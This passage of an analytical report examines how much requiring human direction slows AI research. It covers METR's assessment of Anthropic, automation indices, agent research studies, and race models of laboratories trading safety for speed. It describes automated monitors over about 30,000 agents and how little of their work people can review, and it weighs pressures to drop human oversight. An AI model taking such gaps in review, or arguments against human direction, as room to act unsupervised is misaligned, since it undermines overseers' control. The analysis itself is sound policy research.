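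In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They based the estimate on how each firm's computing power per employee varied with the price of labour relative to computing.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and computing replace each other easily. But the largest models keep growing, so a test near their scale needs more and more computing power. When they counted how many of these tests a firm could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity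 of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

How much human direction would slow research depends on which estimate is right. If the elasticity is 2.58, autonomous AI researchers could keep accelerating without more chips, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, and a rule that stopped them would greatly slow research. If it is near zero, chips would limit research whether humans or AIs directed it. For example, if experiments take 30 per cent of research time and can't get any faster, autonomous research can become at most 3.3 times as fast, and requiring human approval of projects lowers that limit only to 3.1.

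We can't tell from the data which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong, especially the one near zero.

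Some improvements in algorithms also make a big difference only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when training uses a lot of computing power. AI researchers limited to today's chips might therefore invent better algorithms that their laboratory couldn't yet use fully. They might also turn to methods that suit smaller training runs. Firms have had little reason to look for such methods while chips have been plentiful.

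Limits to parallel work could also reduce the penalty. Some problems have to be solved in order, and a thousand researchers who all try the same promising idea make one discovery. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 per 1 per cent gain, and its returns fell much more slowly. If AI agents typically run out of ideas this way, a laboratory gives up little by keeping people in charge. But the agents' results come from one run on one task, and newer models may not stall at the same point.

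Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a laboratory can't use the new model for research until it is ready. Burtsev shows that this delay limits the loop even when research is otherwise very fast. If each generation takes six months and doubles the effect of an earlier improvement, the effect grows 64-fold in three years. If approvals add one month to each generation, it grows 35-fold. Making each generation one-sixth longer therefore removes almost half the gain, because the delays compound.

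Laboratories can shorten the cycle by training a finished model further instead of starting again. If a generation took only a week, a month of approvals would take up most of the cycle.

### Whether faster automation can overcome the bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In their model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

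Tasks that still need people limit how much AI can speed up research, but AI may keep taking over those tasks, which would raise the limit. If people do a tenth of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research can speed up at most 100-fold. If AI then learns half of the remaining tasks, the limit rises to 400-fold. Research can keep accelerating as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough, even if it never reaches zero.

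All of this assumes that AI takes over the remaining tasks as soon as it can, which a law reserving those tasks for people would forbid.

Tadepalli's model shows how fast the human share would have to fall. AI has to learn a growing share of research tasks and become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. He expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed one, and estimates 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for lower running costs. Both exceed one in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against reading that as a probability, because the inputs are uncertain and the model leaves out computing power for experiments.

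His figures imply that better software alone has been reducing the share of AI research that only people can do by about 69 per cent a year. If research effort keeps growing at its recent rate, that share needs to fall by only about 28 per cent a year for acceleration to sustain itself. A government could therefore reduce the share of research reserved for people much more slowly than AI could take it over, without preventing self-sustaining acceleration. But a reserved share of 20 per cent would still have to drop below 4 per cent within five years, and faster once research sped up.

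The rule would also leave some ways for AI to accelerate. When better AI earns a laboratory more money, the laboratory can buy more chips and train still better models without autonomous research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that different feedback loops could sustain acceleration on their own: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Requiring people to direct research would weaken the software and chip-technology loops. AI and robots could still build more chip factories, though that loop would run more slowly.

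### When AI research speeds up and the economy doesn't

Faster AI research may do little for GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. The loop in which AI improves AI requires only the narrow ones. An AI system could become far better at making code run faster, where it can check each result within minutes, without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

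Even within AI research, acceleration may be limited to certain parts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before, and the acceleration would end. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Improvements can also reach a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

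A rule requiring human direction could therefore do a laboratory great harm and the economy very little. In the earlier example, autonomous research had improved software about nine times as much after 17 months as research that required project approval. At 4.5 index points per doubling, the human-directed laboratory would be about 14 points behind. That is almost the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A laboratory that far behind would struggle to sell its models.

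But its customers could buy from a competitor, so much of the laboratory's loss would be another company's gain. If every laboratory followed the rule, customers would have to wait for the better models, but GDP might be only slightly lower than without the rule. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, although AI models improved greatly in that time. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. So 14 more points on the index wouldn't necessarily change most firms' output by much.

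The loss to GDP could still grow later. While improving its own benchmark results, a narrow system might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, and then become useful in hospitals and law firms as well. If human-directed laboratories made the same discovery five years later, the whole economy would get the benefits five years later. That loss could not be predicted from GDP figures for the first few years of the rule.

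## What AI laboratories' experience shows so far

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, although people still directed the work. A laboratory can therefore speed up considerably while keeping people in charge. But the acceleration penalty compares the speed of a laboratory where people direct the research with the speed of one that lets AI run it alone, and nobody has yet observed the second speed.

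### A laboratory that doubled its pace with people in charge

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to its models.

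The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Results from other ways of analysing the same data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR estimates the figure at about 2 and says it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

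Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* also cautions that the index may exaggerate how much the models have improved, because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify the result either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the opening notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, replying in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details would have given competitors a roadmap for going faster.

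METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the gain came mostly from researchers using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

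Even people who have seen much of the internal evidence disagree about how much AI has accelerated research. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's reviewers agree with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but find it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold, as they explain in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). If one real laboratory's speed is this hard to measure, the ratio between its speed and a hypothetical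 laboratory's will be even harder to measure.

### Twelve times the output, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Such answers are weak evidence. In May, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

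Code output is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

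If the 12-fold figure is right and progress is still only 1.7 times as fast, the work that sped up must have taken a little under half of the original time, and everything else must take as long as before. The unchanged part could include training runs, experiments waiting for chips, and people deciding what to do next.

The gain from removing people depends heavily on how much of the remaining delay comes from human direction. If none of it does, removing them would gain nothing. If a fifth does, the speed-up would rise from 1.7 to about 2.1, and if all of it does, to about 26. The same observations are therefore consistent with no penalty for keeping people in charge and with a penalty of about 15 times. A lower true figure for productivity would narrow this range, but not enough to settle the question.

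### How much of the work people still direct

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the definitions and the August 2026 results, which are the source of the shares below.

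| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with no AI or with AI in a smaller role than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |

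In February, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. The increase is striking, but "leads" overstates Claude's independence. At AL4, a person still sets the task and supervises, which is close to approving each project. A rule requiring human-directed research would probably have allowed nearly everything Anthropic measured, as long as supervisors actually judged the plans and results.

The index has weaknesses as a measure of the penalty. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled it from its own work records, including Slack messages, so the company is assessing itself. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Anthropic loosened its control of individual steps in the same months that its models improved, so nobody can tell how much of the faster pace came from the looser control.

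In September, OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

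OpenAI's most useful figure for the penalty is how often people had to intervene. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier used records of real work to judge whether each task had succeeded, and the figure excludes tasks with unclear outcomes.

OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took. On a six-hour task, ten minutes of human help would limit the speed-up to 36 times, however fast the agent worked, and an hour would limit it to six. But people intervened because the agent needed correcting, not because a rule required it, and some of those tasks would have failed without them. Requiring human approval can reduce growth only through tasks that the agent would have completed alone but that had to wait for approval.

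Researchers at OpenAI also seem to keep the most important choices for themselves. Very little of the text its coding agents produce is high-level planning, and the company says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The agents may produce so little planning because they do it badly, or because researchers haven't asked them to do it.

### Where people still add value

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and left them to work alone. Human researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

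For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing credit. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no scientific guidance. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

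The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. They started with ideas much like the researchers' own but then showed poor judgment. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in the first fourteen hours, mostly after small tests, and then argued that no method could work. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

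The agents also failed to use good criticism. An AI reviewer read their drafts in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A researcher who read the first few reviews might have redirected the project in an hour. A laboratory would want that hour of human help even without a rule, so requiring it would not slow projects like these.

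Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. The reviewers had also worked for months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to others. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the choice of model explained the failure. They saw much the same problems, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits that model's abilities in AI research.

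Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between Claude's next step and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, about five months later, did so 64 per cent. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

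Together, these results favour leaving the decision with a person for now. If Claude always overrode the researcher, it would pick the better step more than half the time only if people were going wrong at more than about two thirds of such moments. Human-directed research lets a researcher see Claude's suggestion and refuse it, which may work better than either deciding alone. However, the test counts better steps without measuring how much better they are, and Claude may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

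### Why agents start fast and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this mixture of strong engineering and weak judgment. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person can reach them all. If agents can reach a share λ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

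λ × e^(−pX − aY) + (1 − λ) × e^(−pX)

where X is spending on people, Y is spending on agents, and p and a are the rates at which a dollar spent on each finds apples. Money spent on agents reduces only the first term, so agents working alone can never get the remainder below 1 − λ.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. If $1 million spent on people clears 63 per cent of the tree, people alone need $2.3 million to clear 90 per cent. The cheapest way to clear 90 per cent is to spend $220,000 on agents and then $1.7 million on people, which saves about 16 per cent. No amount spent on agents alone would clear more than 50 per cent, so in this example a laboratory gains nothing from getting rid of people.

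Cunningham and Shetty support the model with evidence from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes through 77 record-setting entries, only four of which credited AI systems. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1 per cent each, one by using faster library code and the other by merging two operations on the chip. People invented Muon, a new training method that saved 21 per cent and has since spread to much larger models. METR's test on this task shows the same pattern, with agents stalling after a few thousand dollars of spending.

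The model's results depend on how high agents can reach, λ, and the estimate of that is rough. Cunningham and Shetty equate the agents' contribution to an already optimised program with about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. They also expect each new generation of agents to reach higher. If λ approaches one, there are no longer any apples that only people can reach, and requiring human approval starts to slow growth.

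### What agents can already do alone

On some tasks, AI agents already seem able to make most of the possible progress. In an AI safety experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its supervisor. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97 per cent.

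The agents worked a total of 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The comparison shows that a laboratory can buy a great deal of research this way without waiting for approvals. It doesn't show that an hour of agent work is worth more than an hour of human work, because the agents spent ten times as long on the problem if each of the two people worked 40 hours. The methods also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and part of the role of human judgment is to find out whether a result holds up outside the test.

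Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The model can test every change itself, so requiring a person to approve each one would slow this work severely.

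A computer could score both of these tasks, but not the questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The penalty may therefore already be large for scored tasks and close to zero for open-ended ones. Its overall size depends on how much AI progress comes from each kind of work, and there is little evidence on that. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it requires open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, requiring people to approve each step could already slow progress substantially, even though agents can't yet write a good paper.

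### Where people have become the delay

As agents write more code, there is more to check, and Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck. This is plausible, since an engineer who used to review code for an hour a day would need the whole working day to read eight times as much at the same speed. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, so choosing among them has become another bottleneck.

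METR, by contrast, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory can often get around a bottleneck once it notices one, as Anthropic has begun to do with its automated code reviewer. But according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR thought human review was a minor delay or expected AI reviewers to replace it.

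Anthropic's monitoring system shows how little of this work people could check themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. At one second per decision, checking them all by hand would have required about 1,700 people working full time for the month.

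A second automated system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. If a transcript takes 15 minutes to read, one person can read those 50 in less than two working days, but reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 600 full-time employees. Like LawZero's guardrail, both systems check only for dangerous behaviour, so they can't replace human direction. But they show that people can supervise research on this scale only by choosing carefully what to review.

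### The experiment that would measure the penalty

None of these studies holds the AI fixed and varies only how much people direct it. METR compared a year of better models with earlier years of weaker ones, and Kirgis and colleagues tried only one level of direction. OpenAI came closest to a controlled change in August, when it tightened security around a single class of models. It reported how much computing power moved to other models, but not how much research it lost.

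A laboratory could run the missing experiment by extending Kirgis and colleagues' method. Researchers would supply questions from papers they had finished but not yet published. An agent would work on each question three times from scratch, under a different approval rule each time but with the same model, tools, computing budget and deadline.

| Rule | What a person must approve |
|---|---|
| Step approval | Each experiment before it runs, and the conclusion drawn from it |
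| Project approval | The research plan and the finished result |
| No approval | Nothing after the question is set |

Testing every rule on the same questions prevents one from looking better just because its questions were easier. The approvers should be experts in the field, but not the original authors, who might steer the agent towards the answer they already know. Nobody should approve work on the same question twice. The laboratory should also test the approvers with some deliberately flawed proposals.

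Under step approval, an agent that runs 300 experiments would need 50 hours of an approver's time if each took ten minutes to review, more than a normal working week. Hiring more approvers can shorten the wait for one to become available, but not the time it takes to understand an experiment, so the laboratory should record waiting time and reading time separately.

Other experts would judge the papers without knowing which rule each was written under. A program could first rewrite every paper in the same style, so that a human approver's wording didn't reveal the rule. The judges should also score drafts from each day of the project, to show how long agents took to reach a given quality under each rule. If agents working without approval reach a publishable standard in four days, and those needing project approval take five, the approval rule makes the work take 1.25 times as long. If only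 the agents with human guidance reach that standard, the rule causes no delay on that question.

The experiment would need roughly 190 questions to measure the difference in success rates to within about ten percentage points, if about half the papers succeed. At $3,000 a run, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, using AI models would cost about $1.7 million, plus computing for the experiments. Judging might be harder, because reviewing 570 final papers at two days each would take 1,140 days of expert time, not counting earlier drafts.

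A test with one agent per approver would still poorly represent a laboratory with 30,000 agents. A second stage could give each approver one, ten and then a hundred agents, and measure when work starts to pile up. The laboratory should repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, since the penalty can grow as AI improves.

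## From lost growth to lost position: the pressure on developers and states

Even a laboratory that knew its acceleration penalty exactly would have to decide whether it could accept that penalty while its competitors did not. A common argument is that no laboratory could. It rests on four claims: autonomous AI researchers are faster, whoever uses them keeps the gain, rivals will use them anyway, and falling behind is worse than the added danger. If all four hold, laboratories will give up human direction even if they would all rather keep it.

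The claim about speed is only partly true today, since agents beat people at some tasks that a computer can score but still do poorly at open-ended research. Chan and colleagues expect full automation to give an AI company a major competitive edge. But safer methods aren't always slower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites models that write out their reasoning before answering, which makes them more capable and easier to oversee. The pressure to drop human direction begins when the guidance a rule requires takes more time than it saves.

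### Cost to the world and cost to one laboratory

Suppose three equally good laboratories share a market worth $90 billion a year. If all three keep people in charge and their next models come out five weeks late, customers have to wait, but each laboratory still has a third of the market. If only one of them keeps people in charge and all its customers leave for better models, it loses $30 billion a year and its competitors gain the same amount. The world loses almost nothing, because customers get the better models on time.

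When keeping humans in charge slows research, the world loses benefits it would otherwise have had, such as years of use of a new medicine, while an individual laboratory mostly loses business to competitors.

A laboratory that slows down also protects its competitors, since a catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's business, but it bears the whole loss from arriving late. Gan (2026) models this conflict in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three laboratories are advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research time to reduce the hazard, the accumulated danger of a catastrophe.

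If the three laboratories decided together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is their monthly discount rate. A laboratory that decides alone demands a cut of at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much an extra month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the threshold for a single laboratory is about 8.3 points, or 33 times the joint threshold. A month of delay that cut the hazard by 2 points would be well worth it for the three laboratories together, but not for any of them alone.

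These thresholds were not measured and depend on the model's assumptions. Gan chose κ to make competing laboratories put half their computing into research, so the model can't be evidence that competition has that effect. The baseline also assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 per cent, the lone laboratory's threshold falls to 1.7 points, which is still about seven times the joint threshold.

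With the same values in the model, a laboratory five weeks behind two evenly matched rivals has a 31 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if it were level with them. The prize is worth three times the rest of a laboratory's value, so catching up would raise the laboratory's expected value by about 3 per cent. If it cared only about its own value, it would accept up to a 3 per cent chance of destroying everything in order to catch up. If all three laboratories took that risk, none would be ahead, and together they would add almost 9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

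But the people who run laboratories would lose more than their company in a catastrophe. If they considered a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing the company, they would accept only about a 0.3 per cent chance of it. Whether falling behind is worse than the added danger therefore depends on how bad each decision-maker considers a catastrophe, even when they face the same market.

### How quickly a slower laboratory loses its lead

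If a laboratory progresses 10 per cent more slowly than its rivals, it covers about 47 weeks' worth of their progress in a year and ends up about five weeks behind where it would have been. A laboratory that starts with a lead uses it up after

lead ÷ handicap

Epoch AI finds that the median model stays the best available for about seven weeks. If a rival then overtakes it, that rival was at most about seven weeks behind when the model came out. A 10 per cent handicap would erase a seven-week lead in about 16 months. The true lead may be longer, because a company sometimes overtakes its own model.

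Open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. They matter because few customers will pay a laboratory for a model that is no better than a free one.

| Lead at the start | 10% slower | 25% slower | 50% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks, over the nearest rival | 16 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 months, over open models | 3.3 years | 16 months | 8 months |
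| 1 year | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |

A small penalty could therefore push a laboratory out of first place within a year and a half, but the laboratory could stay in business for much longer. For a laboratory that only wants to earn enough to continue its research, the second row matters more than the first. A laboratory that starts level with its rivals has no lead to lose, so it falls behind at once.

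A constant handicap is a mild case, because the gap grows much faster if autonomous research keeps accelerating. The size of the gap then also depends on how it is measured. In the earlier example based on Chan and colleagues' equation, autonomous research improves software more than 360-fold in 17 months, while research with project approval improves it 40-fold. The autonomous laboratory passed the 40-fold mark only about two and a half months earlier, but its lead time, which is how long the human-directed laboratory needs to reach its present position, is about 16 months. With a constant 10 per cent handicap, the two measures hardly differ, at 5.2 and 5.8 weeks after a year.

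All this assumes that a laboratory keeps its discoveries secret. If competitors can copy its methods after four months, a human-directed laboratory never falls much more than four months behind, however slow its own research is. In Gan's model, a laboratory that far behind two rivals who are level with each other still has a 27 per cent chance of winning the prize. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the slow pace that suits the whole industry.

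Real laboratories publish late and keep much of their work private. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment, for example, were partly meant to keep useful details from competitors. A competitor that copies a method also needs the computing power to use it. Whoever adopts autonomy therefore keeps the gain for months, perhaps longer if they guard their methods well, and in an accelerating race a few months may be enough.

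### A formal model of the race

The best-known model of such a race is much older than today's AI companies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams that are each trying to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0, no precautions, and 1, full precautions. Its score is

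c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Full precautions always lower a team's score by one point. That point rarely decides the race when µ is large, because teams then differ so much in skill, but when µ is small, a team that would have lost can easily win by taking fewer precautions.

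Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e ÷ µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

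s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives a value above 1, teams take full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. In the same case, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The better of two teams has an average capability of two thirds, so the winner's average safety is one third and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If all teams know each other's capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e. The average lead in the same case is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent.

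The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 4, so skill matters more | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are never safer with some information about capabilities than with none. Their result on how large a lead must be is more useful for human-directed research. When capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least the delay they cause multiplied by its enmity toward its rivals. With full enmity (a value of 1), a laboratory seven weeks ahead can accept a rule that delays it by up to seven weeks. If its enmity is only 0.5, because it half trusts its rivals with the technology, it can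 accept a delay of up to 14 weeks.

The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, whereas AI companies compete again with every new AI system and several can prosper at once. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that a team can't wait to see what the others do. The model shows how sensible teams could end up taking risks that none of them wants, but its percentages apply only within the model.

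### When a small safety tax changes behaviour

The political scientist Robert Trager and various co-authors have since studied the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up by choosing the safer way. In the model in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a developer divides its computing power between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (computing for performance)^β

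s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, A and B set the scale, and α and β measure how well extra computing works. The exponent θ measures the tax, which is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is zero, better performance adds no difficulty.

If α and β are both one half, a developer given four times as much computing for each purpose doubles its performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 41 per cent if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by half if θ is 2. Cheap computing therefore makes the race safer when the tax is low and more dangerous when it is high. The tax can be zero or negative when customers will buy only a safe product, as with self-driving cars.

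Jensen and colleagues also considered what happens when one developer gets cheaper computing than its competitor. If the advantage is large enough, the risk of disaster falls towards zero, because the competitor can't keep up and the leader can spend freely on safety. But a small advantage can increase the risk. A modest government subsidy meant to protect a human-directed laboratory might therefore make the race more dangerous.

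Even a tiny slowdown from keeping humans in charge can change behaviour if a tiny lead decides who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that such decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that, except in very decisive races, states take fewer risks when they know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A state that sees it is far behind may stop competing.

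Gan's model shows how strongly decisiveness can matter:

| How much a head start helps | Computing put into research | Time to reach the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as in the baseline | 8% | 29.4 months |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months |
| Twice as much as in the baseline | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months |

The number of competitors has a similar effect. Laboratories would put 11 per cent of their computing into research if there were two of them, and 95 per cent if there were four. The model doesn't show which row is closest to the real market. If most customers choose whichever AI system is best that month, a five-week handicap could lose a laboratory many of them. If they sign long contracts, or need only a good enough system, they may not notice it.

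Making safety easier to achieve doesn't always make the race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager and four co-authors in which developers respond to an easier safety method by taking more risk elsewhere. Suppose a new tool halves the time people need to approve an experiment. A laboratory could check twice as many experiments at its old speed, but in a close race it has a reason to check the same number and go faster.

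This response can cancel the whole benefit in the model. But a developer that already runs as fast as it can has no speed left to gain, so making safety easier to achieve always reduces its risk. Small improvements are least reliable at reducing risk when developers are already somewhat careful, because those developers have the most room to speed up. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would make things worse overall in practice. In Gan's model, making safety research between 25 and 100 per cent more productive reduces the risk, but laboratories race faster in response, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain.

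For human direction to survive, the acceleration penalty therefore has to be low compared with the leads that decide the race, not just low in absolute terms. Laboratories also must not use every improvement in oversight to go faster.

### Whether rivals would go ahead anyway

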